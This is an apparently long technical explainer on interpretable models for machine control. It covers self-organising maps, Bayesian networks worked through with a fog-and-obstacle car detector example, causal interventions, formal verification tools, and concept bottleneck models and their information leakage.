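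Selecting the closest unit makes the encoder hard to train. A network learns from gradients, which measure how much the error changes when a weight changes slightly. A slight change in zₑ usually leaves the same unit closest, so the reconstruction from z_q does not change and the encoder gets no useful gradient from it. An earlier model, VQ-VAE, copies the gradient at z_q back to zₑ, as if the two were the same point. This is a poor approximation on a map with few units, where the two may be far apart. SOM-VAE instead makes a second reconstruction directly from zₑ, which gives the encoder an ordinary gradient.

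Fortuin and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, using maps of 16 units. They used normalised mutual information, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how well the units matched the true digits. SOM-VAE scored 0.594. With copied gradients it scored 0.436, and with neither remedy it scored 0.001, so learning had failed. An ordinary map of the raw pixels scored 0.342, but a map of the same pixels trained with gradients scored 0.519. Most of the improvement over the ordinary map therefore came from the training method rather than the deep features.

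For sequences, SOM-VAE adds a transition model, a table of the probabilities that each unit will be followed by any given unit, including itself. A map of 64 units has 4,096 such probabilities. Training raises the probabilities of observed transitions and penalises high probabilities for jumps to distant units. A person can use the table to forecast which few kinds of situation usually follow the current one.

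The forecasts were much less impressive on real intensive care records. Fortuin and colleagues measured how much a patient's map unit revealed about the severity of their condition over the next six hours. The score was 0.047 out of 1 with the transition model and 0.041 without it. *K-means*, a standard clustering method with no grid, also scored 0.041. Unlike the other methods, the map placed the sickest patients in compact areas. Fortuin and colleagues show two patients who started in the same map unit, one of whom stayed in the healthier areas and went home, while the other moved into the areas of severe illness and died. These two chosen cases illustrate how a doctor might use the map, but they do not show that doctors would make better decisions with it.

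These units are harder to interpret than those of the robot arm or the aircraft, because each one stores values for unnamed features that the encoder learned. The decoder can turn these values into a typical input, such as an image of a digit, but the decoder is another deep network, and its output may leave out details that affected which unit won. Fortuin and colleagues made the intensive-care map easier to interpret by colouring each unit according to the average severity of illness among the patients assigned to it. The colours don't explain why the encoder placed those patients there.

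The encoder also determines which situations count as close. An engineer who builds a map of speeds and distances can see and change the scale of each variable, but in SOM-VAE the equivalent choice is spread across the network's weights. If the encoder produces similar encodings for a pedestrian and a signpost, both can fall on the same unit, each at a small distance from it, and the map will not reveal the error.

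If a designer attached a local rule to each SOM-VAE unit, a person could read and replace the rule but could not easily tell which situations it would cover, and retraining the encoder could change those situations. Fortuin and colleagues left using the transition model for prediction to future work. They also suggested learning the links between units from the data instead of fixing a grid, as growing neural gas and FloatSOM do for maps without a deep encoder.

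### Maps that store skills

A map can also store skills instead of situations. *Self-Organizing Maps as a Storage and Transfer Mechanism in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal and Bouffanais, 2018) tests this with a simulated agent that learns five navigation tasks with different goals. Each skill is stored as the weights of a linear formula for future reward, on a map that adds units as needed. When the agent learns a new task, it finds the stored skill most similar to its current estimate and uses that skill to choose some of its exploratory moves. This sped up learning on the two tasks that resembled an earlier one, but made little difference on the two that did not. The map also needed fewer units per task as the number of tasks grew towards 1,000. Its layout shows which skills are alike. On one map of 64 units, three related tasks shared 20 units, while the two unrelated tasks took 19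 and 25. However, the method works only for tasks that differ solely in their rewards, and the stored weights are hard to interpret individually. The map also guides only exploration, so once training ends, the agent acts on its own learned values and editing the map no longer changes what it does.

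## How a Bayesian network works and what can be read from it

A self-organising map groups situations by similarity. It cannot weigh uncertain evidence about something the car has not seen, but a Bayesian network can, using named variables and stated probabilities. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term "Bayesian network" in 1985. These networks first became popular in expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge, and researchers later learned to fit them to data.

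### Nodes, arrows and tables

Suppose a car has a deep network that raises an alarm when it detects an obstacle on the road. The detector works well in clear air but poorly in fog. A Bayesian network for this situation needs three variables, Obstacle, Fog and Alarm, each with the values yes and no. Each variable is a node. Arrows run from Obstacle to Alarm and from Fog to Alarm, so Obstacle and Fog are the "parents" of Alarm. Following the arrows from a node must never lead back to that node.

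Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists the variable's probabilities under each combination of its parents' values. Obstacle has no parents, so its table holds a single figure: an obstacle is present 5% of the time. Fog also has one figure, say 10%. Alarm has two parents and four rows:

| Obstacle | Fog | Chance of alarm | Chance of no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.02 |
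| Yes | Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| No | No | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| No | Yes | 0.10 | 0.90 |

These numbers fix the probability of every combination of values. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, gives the general rule, which multiplies one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

For example, the chance of an obstacle, fog and no alarm all at once is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.002.

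*Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* derives this rule in two steps. The chain rule of probability holds for any variables, and here it gives P(obstacle) × P(fog | obstacle) × P(alarm | obstacle, fog). The network has no arrow between Obstacle and Fog, so P(fog | obstacle) simplifies to P(fog). Leaving out that arrow therefore assumes that obstacles are just as common in fog as in clear air. If that assumption is false, none of the numbers in the tables will look wrong, so a reader has to notice the missing arrow in the graph.

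Missing arrows also reduce the number of probabilities the network needs. Three yes-or-no variables would need seven probabilities without any independence assumptions, and this network needs six. Ten such variables would need 1,023, but a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 80.

### How evidence changes a belief

The car cannot observe Obstacle directly, so the program starts with a 5% probability that an obstacle is present. To update this, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of values that fit the evidence, then calculates what share of that total comes from combinations with an obstacle.

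Suppose the air is clear and the alarm is silent. The probability that there is an obstacle and the detector missed it is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the probability that the road is empty and there is no alarm is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. The chance of an obstacle is therefore 0.001 / 0.932, or about 0.1%. In fog, the same two probabilities are 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 and 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the chance of an obstacle is 0.020 / 0.875, or about 2.3%. Silence is weaker evidence of an empty road in fog because the detector misses 40% of obstacles there, compared with 2% in clear air.

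The car may not know whether there is fog, for instance because a visibility sensor has failed. The program then sums over both possibilities, weighted by how likely each is, and gets 0.3%. Heckerman lists the ability to handle missing observations among the main advantages of Bayesian networks. Many other models predict poorly when an input is missing, because they do not store how the inputs relate to one another.

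Evidence can also link two variables that were independent. When the alarm sounds and the weather is unknown, the chance of an obstacle is 64%. Learning that there is fog lowers the chance to 24%, because fog makes a false alarm more likely. Without evidence about the alarm, fog would not change the chance of an obstacle in this network.

### From a belief to an action

An engineer can extend the network to choose actions by adding a decision node (brake or drive on) and a node for the loss from each outcome. The extended network is called an influence diagram. Suppose that braking has a loss of 1, a collision has a loss of 100, braking always prevents a collision, and driving on always hits any obstacle that is there. Driving on then has an expected loss of 100 times the chance of an obstacle, so the car should brake whenever that chance is above 1%.

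| Fog | Alarm | Chance of obstacle | Expected cost of driving on | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1% | 0.1 | Drive on |
| No | Yes | 72% | 72 | Brake |
| Yes | No | 2.3% | 2.3 | Brake |
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 24 | Brake |

Anyone can read the car's whole behaviour from these four rows. In fog, the car brakes whether or not the alarm sounds, so at these costs the detector makes no difference there. If the designers did not intend this, they can get a better detector or reconsider the costs.

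### Finding and correcting a wrong number

Suppose the table wrongly gives the detection rate in fog as 0.90 instead of 0.60. After a silent alarm in fog, the calculated chance of an obstacle is then 0.005 / 0.860, or about 0.6%. This is below 1%, so the car drives on. An engineer can see the number in the row labelled "obstacle, fog" and correct it without retraining anything, but 0.90 looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the true rate.

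The detection rate in the table can be somewhat wrong without changing what the car does. The car brakes in fog as long as the rate is below about 0.83, so an estimate of 0.75 would lead to the same action as the correct 0.60. Heckerman notes that people can rarely say whether a probability is 0.601 or 0.599, but that most decisions do not depend on such small differences, and that a sensitivity analysis shows when they do.

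Engineers can also correct the table with data. In Heckerman's method, they express their initial estimate as a number of imagined cases and add the real ones. If they treat 0.90 as nine catches in ten imagined cases, and the detector then catches 60 of 100 real obstacles in fog, the new entry is (9 + 60) / (10 + 100) = 0.63, and the car brakes. If they had been more confident and counted the estimate as 1,000 cases, the new entry would be 0.87 and the car would still drive on. Obstacles in fog occur in only 0.5% of moments, so collecting 100 of them takes about 20,000 separate moments, and someone has to confirm that each obstacle was really there.

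The overall alarm rate is a warning sign that is easier to check. With the wrong entry, the network predicts an alarm in 14% of foggy moments, but the true figure is 12.5%. An engineer with several thousand foggy moments on record could notice the gap without knowing when obstacles were present. However, the gap would not show which number was wrong, because an overestimated false-alarm rate would have the same effect.

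Correcting one entry does not change the other entries, but it can change many conclusions. If an engineer lowers the chance of an obstacle from 5% to 1% for motorway driving, the chance of an obstacle when the alarm stays silent in fog falls to about 0.4%, and the car no longer brakes. Anyone investigating a failure to brake therefore has to check the obstacle rate and the costs as well as the detector's table.

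### Observing and intervening

So far the car has only observed its alarm. Now suppose a technician disconnects it, so that its silence gives no information about the road. If the program treats the silence as an ordinary observation in clear air, it will put the chance of an obstacle at 0.1% and drive on. The correct figure is the original 5%, and the car should brake.

Disconnecting the alarm is an intervention, which means setting a variable by hand and letting the rest of the system respond. To calculate its effect, the program deletes the arrows that lead into the variable, fixes its value, and leaves every other table unchanged. Researchers write the result as P(obstacle | do(no alarm)) to distinguish it from P(obstacle | no alarm). In this example the two probabilities differ by a factor of almost 50.

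For Fog, the two calculations agree because no arrows lead into it. If engineers fill a test track with artificial fog, there are no arrows to delete, and the detector performs as it would in natural fog, as long as the artificial fog affects the camera in the same way.

The program needs a separate input showing that someone has intervened, because a silent alarm looks the same either way. A designer can add a node, "detector connected", with an arrow from it to Alarm. Silence from a disconnected detector would then leave the belief at 5%.

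### When arrows stand for causes

This calculation works only if the arrows run from causes to effects, which the definition of a Bayesian network does not require. For clear air, an engineer could draw the arrow from Alarm to Obstacle instead. Alarm would then have probability 0.068, and Obstacle would have probability 0.72 after an alarm and 0.001 after silence. Every observation would lead to the same belief as before. But anyone who used this network to predict the effect of disconnecting the alarm would wrongly conclude that it lowers the probability of an obstacle to 0.001.

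*To do or not to do* (2021), which looks for causal relations in smart homes, explains that an arrow in a Bayesian network means only that one variable's probabilities depend on another's value. Bayesian networks and causal diagrams differ in how people construct and use them. Some useful Bayesian networks have arrows that don't follow the direction of causation. In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) train networks for approving loans in which the arrows lead away from the applicant's creditworthiness, although the other variables include age, which creditworthiness obviously does not cause.

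Heckerman recommends drawing arrows from causes to their direct effects, partly because people find causes easy to name. Drawing them this way also keeps the graph sparse. If an engineer adds the fog example's variables in the order Alarm, Obstacle, Fog, all three pairs need arrows, because Obstacle and Fog depend on each other once the alarm is known.

A program can learn some of the arrows from data. In one test that Heckerman describes, a program received 10,000 cases generated from a 37-variable network for managing patients on ventilators, and recovered the whole graph except for one arrow. The test was favourable because the cases came from a Bayesian network and every variable was recorded.

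Observational data on only two variables cannot show the direction of causation. Heckerman's example is a link between seeing an advertisement and buying the product. The advertisement may cause the purchase, the purchase may lead people to notice the advertisement, a hidden factor may cause both, or the link may result from how people entered the data set. Data on two further variables, income and location, can sometimes rule out all but the first explanation. This requires the *causal Markov condition*, the assumption that the true causal graph is also a valid Bayesian network for the data. A randomised experiment avoids the problem, but it can be expensive or unethical.

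Heckerman also analyses a survey of 10,318 school leavers in Wisconsin. The two best networks without hidden variables differed only in the direction of the arrow between parental encouragement and IQ. Both had an arrow from social status to IQ, which Heckerman found suspicious. Adding a hidden variable greatly improved the fit and produced two networks with equal scores. In one, social status affects IQ through the hidden variable, and in the other, the hidden variable causes both social status and IQ. Raising a family's status would affect IQ only in the first network, and there is no reason in the survey data to prefer either network.

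*A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013) warns against blindly applying methods for learning ordinary networks to causal ones. For a controller, the arrows that are safest to treat as causal are those that engineers know from the machine's design or have tested by intervening. For example, engineers know that fog affects the camera and that the alarm does not affect the fog.

### Networks that run over time

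A car receives a new reading many times a second, and an obstacle present at one reading is probably still there at the next. A dynamic Bayesian network represents this dependence by repeating the same variables at every time step, with arrows from one step to the next. In the example, an arrow would run from Obstacle at one step to Obstacle at the next.

Suppose an obstacle stays from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and a new one appears on an empty road with probability 0.005. At each step, the program uses its current belief b to predict the probability of an obstacle, 0.9b + 0.005(1 − b), and then updates this prediction with the new reading as before. In fog, the belief is 2.3% after one silent reading, 1.1% after two and 0.7% after three. The car therefore brakes after the first two readings and drives on after the third, so the detector is now useful in fog.

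This result depends on another missing arrow, the one from each reading to the next. The network links readings only through Obstacle and Fog, so it treats misses as independent once those two are known. But if the detector fails to recognise a person in dark clothing once, it will probably fail again a tenth of a second later. If its errors always repeated, the true chance of an obstacle would stay above 2% however long the detector reported nothing, and the car should keep braking. An engineer can see this assumption in the graph and test it by comparing successive readings from real obstacles.

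Dynamic networks can also include the car's actions, which makes them useful for planning. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Briglia, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with two time steps, in which each variable of the next state depends on a few current variables and actions. If the state has ten yes-or-no variables and the car can either brake or not, a single table giving the probability of each next state for every current state and action needs about two million entries. If each new variable depends on only three of the current variables and actions, ten tables with 80 rows in total are enough.

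### Checking a network formally

A person can read every entry in a network and still miss what the entries imply together. Stepka and colleagues therefore translate the network into Boolean logic, the logic of *and*, *or* and *not*, so that software can check a property for every possible input. The method has four steps:

1. The user picks the variable to predict and a threshold, so that each combination of evidence leads to one of two decisions.
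2. The program compiles the network into a decision diagram, which works like a flowchart. Each level branches on the value of one variable, and every path ends in one of the decisions.
3. It rewrites the diagram as a Boolean formula and adds the opposite of the property that the user wants to check.
4. A solver searches for values that make the whole formula true. Any such values are a counterexample. If there are none, the property always holds.

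An *if-then* property in the fog example would be "if there is fog and no alarm, brake". With the correct table and a threshold of 1%, the solver would find no counterexample. With the wrong entry of 0.90, it would return fog and no alarm as a counterexample. An engineer who was sure of the rule could therefore find the error without knowing the true detection rate.

The method can also test *monotonicity*, meaning that the decision changes at most once as a variable increases. A loan applicant should not qualify with few assets, fail with average assets, and qualify again with many. The program makes three copies of the network, gives them increasing values of the variable, and searches for a case where the middle copy's decision differs from the other two.

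Stepka and colleagues tried both checks on ten loan networks trained on the same set of about 7,000 credit records. Five networks broke all 11 expert rules, and the best satisfied seven. Test accuracy was a poor guide to how many rules a network satisfied, since it ranged only from 68% to 72%, and one of the networks that broke every rule was among the most accurate. The network that satisfied seven rules failed the monotonicity check, which the five that broke every rule all passed. A network can pass that check by making the same decision whatever the applicant's assets are, so the properties have to be chosen together.

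The speed tests used networks with 3 to 76 variables. Translation took two seconds for the smallest network and nearly five minutes for the largest, but each check afterwards took less than seven seconds on average. The translation keeps only the final decision. A chance of 1.1% and a chance of 90% both become "brake", so the formula cannot show how close a case was.

Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2025), in *BayesL*, keep the probabilities. BayesL is a query language in which a user can ask for a probability, compare it with a threshold, or find the likeliest explanation of some evidence. It can also test whether two variables are independent given others, using the arrows alone. And a query can include a hypothetical change to a table. For the fog example, an engineer could write:

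P(Obstacle = yes | Alarm = no, Fog = yes) > 0.01 [Alarm = yes | Obstacle = yes, Fog = yes ↦ 0.90]

The part in square brackets replaces the detection rate for this query only. The comparison is true with the original table and false with the replacement, so the engineer learns that braking in fog depends on that entry. Changing one row is not an intervention. To represent a disconnected alarm, the engineer would have to set all four of Alarm's rows to "no alarm" and then ask for the chance of an obstacle.

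Nicoletti and colleagues tested BayesL on a laptop, using networks with 5 to 1,041 variables. On the largest, a medical network for diagnosing nerve and muscle diseases, computing simple probabilities took less than a second. Finding the most likely values of two variables took about two and a half minutes, and searching for the most likely values of all the variables ran out of memory. The program completed that search in two minutes when it estimated the answer from random samples instead, but sampling gives only statistical guarantees and works badly for rare events.

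Their results also unintentionally give a reason to compute such answers instead of judging them by eye. The written explanation beside one query gives the probability of a severe finding as 0.1, but the program calculated 0.01. Beside another, the explanation gives an older driver's chance of a severe accident as 0.15, but the program calculated 0.074.

Both teams used the same 76-variable network for diagnosing printer faults, and BayesL answered every query on it within six seconds. The translation into logic took much longer, but the compiled formula covers every combination of evidence, while a BayesL query covers only the evidence specified in it. Neither method is designed for dynamic networks, though Nicoletti and colleagues point to separate 2026 work by Aghamov and colleagues on checking how independence between variables changes over time. No such check compares the tables with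 what happens on the road, so a network with a wrong table can pass if the rule is also wrong.

### The cost of calculation

The fog example needs only a few multiplications, but larger networks can be very hard to calculate with. Heckerman cites proofs that finding exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the "P versus NP" question, which was still open in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026).

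Calculation time depends more on the shape of the graph than on the number of variables. In a tree, it grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The calculation becomes harder when the graph has loops, meaning that two variables are connected by more than one route, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The usual measure of this difficulty is *treewidth*, roughly the number of variables that the program must consider together at some point. Briglia and colleagues give the computation needed for a standard exact method as proportional to d · cʷ, where d is the number of variables, c is the largest number of values any variable has, and w is the treewidth. For yes-or-no variables, a treewidth of 10 means about a thousand combinations per variable, and 50 means about a quadrillion.

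Inference can be intractable even in a sparse graph. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) shows that randomly generated networks lose their low treewidth quite suddenly as arrows are added, while the graph is still sparse. Designers can limit treewidth from the start. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) cites evidence that this reduces accuracy only slightly on real data and may improve predictions for new cases. However, finding the best network within the limit is NP-hard for any limit above one.

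Proofs that exact methods must take time exponential in the treewidth assume the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems always require exponential time. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that an AI model had disproved it. OpenAI checked its proof in Lean, a language for verifying proofs, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions of such problems, much as exact inference adds up combinations, but it is still slower than polynomial time. Inference remains NP-hard, and a car that must decide within a tenth of a second still needs a simple graph.

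Tables can become unmanageable even when the graph is simple, because the number of entries is the number of values of the variable multiplied by the number of values of each parent. If rain, glare, darkness, dirt on the lens and four other conditions affected the detector as well as fog and obstacles, Alarm would have ten parents and its table would have 1,024 rows. Few people would read them all, and many of the combinations of conditions would be too rare to measure.

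A table also cannot take a continuous parent, such as visibility in metres, which is one reason Briglia and colleagues allow neural networks to replace some tables. Alternatively, an engineer can divide the scale into bands. If fog is defined as visibility below 200 metres, the car will use the same detection rate of 0.60 at 20 metres and at 190 metres.

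## Bayesian networks joined to deep perception

The Bayesian network in the fog example starts from named facts, such as whether the alarm has sounded. A camera supplies pixels, and nobody could write a conditional probability table for a million of them. A deep network can extract the named facts from the image and pass them to the Bayesian network for inference. Wang and Yeung (2016), in *Towards Bayesian Deep Learning*, surveyed systems of this kind, including some used for control. They argued that deep learning had made major advances in perception, but that graphical models, the family that includes Bayesian networks, were still more powerful for inference. In their framework, the results of inference also feed back to improve perception. For instance, a high probability of fog could make the deep network more likely to classify a faint shape as a pedestrian.

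### Why the deep part's probabilities must be calibrated

If the deep obstacle detector outputs a probability instead of a yes or no, the Bayesian network can take the detector's uncertainty into account. Suppose half of the detector's training images contained obstacles. An output of 0.1 then means that such an image is nine times as likely on an empty road as on a blocked one. In real driving, an obstacle is present only 5% of the time, so the Bayesian network calculates the probability of an obstacle as 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 9), or about 0.6%. This is below the 1% threshold from the earlier example, so the car drives on.

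The calculation is correct only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that among images like those it was trained on, one in ten with an output of 0.1 contains an obstacle. If three in ten do, an image with that output is only 2.3 times as likely on an empty road as on one with an obstacle. The chance of an obstacle is then 2.2%, so the car should brake, but it will make the wrong choice even if every table in the Bayesian network is right. Engineers can't find the problem by measuring the detector's accuracy, because "no obstacle" is the better guess in both cases. They can find it by grouping past images by the detector's output and counting how many in each group contained an obstacle, although a detector calibrated on clear days may not stay calibrated in snow.

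Designers often split a concept with several values into separate yes-or-no outputs, a shortcut that damages calibration. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on points from four intertwined spirals, some much more common than others. The model predicted the most common spiral too often and often gave two spirals a probability near one for the same point. A pedestrian detector with the same fault could report both "standing" and "walking" as almost certain, and a Bayesian network has no sensible way to use both.

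### Neural functions in place of tables

Designers can also put neural networks inside the Bayesian network. In Briglia and Mariani's Neural Bayesian Networks, the graph stays the same, but neural networks can replace some or all of its probability tables. Each neural network takes the values of a node's parents and returns a full probability distribution for that node. One version, a mixture density network, describes the outcome as a blend of several bell curves. It could represent a pedestrian who will probably be either standing still or walking a moment from now, which a single bell curve could not.

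The benchmark compared the new software with established libraries on synthetic networks and 13 published ones. On synthetic networks of discrete variables, where tables work well, it was as accurate as pgmpy, a standard library. The neural functions helped when continuous outcomes had several likely ranges. In those cases, their error was between 33% and 60% of that of a linear model with one bell curve, and giving the linear model 16 times as much data did not improve its fit. Where the linear model was correct, pgmpy did better because it calculates the answer exactly, while the new software estimates it from samples. On networks of 1,000 variables, pgmpy's error was 0.039 and the new software's was 0.074.

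The neural functions were also slow to train, exceeding a 20-minute limit on networks of 500 variables. On a published healthcare network with seven variables, their error was six times that of Pyro, a general-purpose probability library, while a nearest-neighbour method in the same software did far better than both. Engineers cannot tell from the graph which kind of function will suit a variable, so they have to test the alternatives.

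Speed depends on how many queries the system runs at once. The fastest methods took less than 0.1 milliseconds per query in batches of 1,024. A single query about continuous variables took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.6 milliseconds for pgmpy. A controller that compares many possible actions would benefit from batching, but one that runs a single query at each step would not.

A person can still read the graph, spot a missing arrow and replace one variable's function without touching the others, but there are no longer any table rows to read. If detection depends only on visibility, an engineer can plot the function and read the curve as easily as a table. With ten parents, no single plot can show the whole function. The engineer also cannot simply overwrite a wrong value at 40 metres. The function has to be retrained, which may change its values at other distances. Briglia and Mariani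 assumed that the graph was correct and the data complete, and they left tests on agents' decisions to future work.

### Concept layers

In a concept layer, the named facts are part of the deep model itself. The standard design is the concept bottleneck model, introduced in 2020. Its first part, the encoder, turns the input into a value for each concept, such as "pedestrian present" or "pedestrian facing the road". Its second part, often a weighted sum, turns these values into an answer. Each training example includes the correct concept values and answer, and training penalises errors in both. A person who notices a wrong concept value can overwrite it, and the second part then recalculates the answer.

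The usual second part connects every concept directly to the answer and no concept to any other. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that this can mislead people. If a model predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough", a reader might conclude that treating the cough would reduce the risk of cancer. Correcting one concept also doesn't update the others. When a doctor changes "smoker" from no to yes, the model's value for "bronchitis" stays the same, although smoking makes bronchitis more likely.

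### A causal graph over the concepts

De Felice and colleagues therefore arrange the concepts in a causal graph that leads to the answer. Their model works in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the input into a separate list of numbers for each concept.
2. The model predicts the concepts that have no parents directly from their lists.
3. It calculates every other concept as a weighted sum of its parents' values. A small extra network reads the concept's own list and sets the weights.
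4. It repeats step 3 down the graph until it reaches the answer.

Correcting one concept now changes everything below it. The weights are also visible, but they differ for every input. A person can therefore see how the model reached one answer but cannot predict the next, and has no permanent weight to edit.

The graph also does not specify whether a cause makes its effect more or less likely. In a worked example from De Felice and colleagues, the model predicts that a patient is not breathless because a strong negative weight on "tuberculosis or lung cancer" outweighs a positive one on bronchitis. The arrow from "tuberculosis or lung cancer" is correct, since both diseases affect breathing, but a doctor would expect its weight to be positive.

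The tests used data from five published Bayesian networks with 8 to 56 variables, and images of coloured digits, celebrity faces, birds and chest X-rays. De Felice and colleagues drew 10,000 cases from each Bayesian network and scrambled the values with noise, so that the encoder had to decode them. Their causal model was about as accurate throughout as an ordinary deep network and several kinds of concept model. On Asia, a small network about lung disease, the causal model scored 71.4% and the deep network 71.0%. On birds, the causal model scored 58.1% and the deep network 60.3%.

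To test corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true ones, starting at the top of the graph. Accuracy on the answer and the remaining concepts rose faster in the causal model than in the others. The advantage was clearest on digits with a misleading colour, where green marked every odd digit during training but every even digit during testing. All the models failed at first. When given the correct digit, the causal model judged odd or even correctly about 90% of the time. It improved more than any other model because its graph had no arrow from colour to the answer.

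A causal graph can also block an unwanted influence. De Felice and colleagues built an artificial hiring task in which "attractive" affects "should be hired" only through "qualified". Setting "qualified" by hand cut the measured effect of "attractive" to zero. In an ordinary concept model with a linear second part, the same step raised the effect from 12.3% to 21.9%. But the zero applies only to the value of the concept "attractive", so information about a person's looks could still affect the decision through the weights that the extra network sets from the photograph.

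Another of their results suggests how much information can take that route. When they removed every concept from the Asia model except "smoker", it still predicted breathlessness with 70.8% accuracy, while an ordinary concept model with a linear second part fell to 56.0%. De Felice and colleagues count this as a strength because the model still works when concepts are missing. But it also means that a person could no longer read most of what determined the answer.

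### When the graph is wrong

In these tests, an automatic procedure built the graph. A search algorithm looked for dependencies in the data, and a language model, supplied with retrieved documents, set the direction of uncertain arrows or removed them. The resulting graphs had one mistake on the Asia network, whose true graph has 8 arrows, 7 on a protein network with 17 arrows, and 22 on a weather network with 66. The language model did badly when it built the whole graph alone, making 543 mistakes on a patient-monitoring network for which the combined procedure made 10.

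De Felice and colleagues also deliberately damaged the graphs by reversing, adding and removing arrows. Accuracy hardly changed, even when they altered as many arrows as the graph contained. It was 70.2% on Asia, and it fell from 74.1% to 72.4% on the weather network. They present this as robustness, which it is for prediction, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on the graph, because a model with a badly wrong graph would pass an accuracy test. They did not measure corrections on the damaged graphs. Since corrections follow the arrows, correcting one concept could make another concept wrong if the arrow between them is wrong.

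### Weighing the image against the graph

A correction that spreads through a graph can conflict with what the encoder detects. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, deal with this by keeping the two sources separate. One is a neural predictor that gives probabilities for each concept from the image. The other is a causal Bayesian network over the concepts and the answer, which a program converts into a circuit of sums and products. Each query takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but some graphs produce very large circuits.

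Without corrections, the model considers every combination of concepts, multiplies its probability given the image by the probability of the answer given those concepts, and adds up the results. When a person corrects a concept, the model has two incomplete sources for the others. The predictor has seen the image but does not take the correction into account. The circuit works out what the correction implies but has not seen the image. The model combines them as

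(probability from the predictor)^(1−α) × (probability from the circuit)^α,

and rescales the results to add up to one. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the circuit counts.

In one of Chen and Zhao's tasks, a model adds two handwritten digits. They generated the pairs so that the second digit is one more than the first 80% of the time. If a person corrects the first digit to 3, the circuit gives the second digit an 80% chance of being 4 and about a 2% chance of being 9. From a distorted image, the predictor might give 10% to 4 and 60% to 9. The answer then depends on α, a setting that the person may never see. If α is 0.9, 4 is favoured by a factor of about 20. If α is 0.3, 9 is narrowly favoured.

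Chen and Zhao compared their model with five others, including De Felice and colleagues' model, on two of the published Bayesian networks, the digit sums and celebrity faces. On ordinary test data, all the models did about equally well and improved with corrections. They differed more when the test images were unlike the training images. Turning the images upside down reduced the predictors' accuracy on individual concepts from over 92% to below 20% for digits, and from over 85% to about 50% for faces. Chen and Zhao's model then led the next best by 23% after one correction on digits, and by 24% after two on faces. It also did best after corrections when the experimenters reversed the digits' colours or altered the pixels to fool the predictor.

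These tasks suited the method. Chen and Zhao assumed a known graph, and for the digit sums they used the rule that had generated the data. For the faces, they drew the graph by hand and defined each class as a combination of the five concepts, so correcting all five determines the class. They also set α to 0.9 for the altered images, whereas 0.3 had worked best for ordinary ones. A car on the road would have to detect when its images had become unfamiliar. Chen and Zhao suggest linking α to a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but have not tested this.

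Their error bound is a weighted sum of the predictor's error and the circuit's error about the concepts, plus the circuit's error in going from concepts to the answer. Raising α shifts weight from the predictor's error to the circuit's error about the concepts.

### Information that escapes the named concepts

A concept's value can contain more than its name suggests, although a person who reads or corrects the concept assumes it does not. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. The task is to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes using eight concepts, one of which is "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, and no other concept separates them. A classifier that received the true concepts got 60% of the pictures right. An ordinary concept model got 91% right, so it must have used information that the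 true concepts do not contain.

Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. For example, the encoder might give "tops" a value of 0.90 for T-shirts and 0.99 for pullovers. A person would read both as "almost certainly a top", but the second part of the model can learn to use the difference to tell T-shirts from pullovers. Training encourages this because it rewards correct answers and does not penalise the extra information.

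Corrections then reduce accuracy. To record a person's "yes", the usual method sets the concept to the 95th percentile of its past values. This gives the T-shirt and the pullover the same value, which removes the hidden signal. In the clothing test, accuracy fell to about 60% as the number of corrections grew, even though each correction was true.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage directly by leaving some facts about each image out of the concept set. They then tested how much the concept layer reduced uncertainty about those facts, beyond what could be inferred from the true concepts. On Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, the concept layer removed 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. An ordinary deep network removed 43%. Some concept models that represent each concept with a longer list of numbers leaked more than an ordinary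 network.

### Remedies and their price

Almudévar and colleagues propose an extra penalty during training as a remedy. It applies whenever a concept's internal value differs from what the concept's label alone would predict, so it penalises any extra information. The table shows leakage about withheld task-relevant facts and accuracy on the task, both in per cent.

| Images | Leakage, no penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Leakage, weak penalty | Accuracy, weak penalty | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, strong penalty |
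|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1 | 99.9 | 10.7 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| Scenes (Shapes3D) | 18.1 | 100.0 | 2.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Mixed photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 | 73.8 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 17.6 | 70.5 |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8 | 77.6 | 3.4 | 78.3 | 2.4 | 73.5 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4 | 91.1 | 1.0 | 90.6 | 0.7 | 88.7 |

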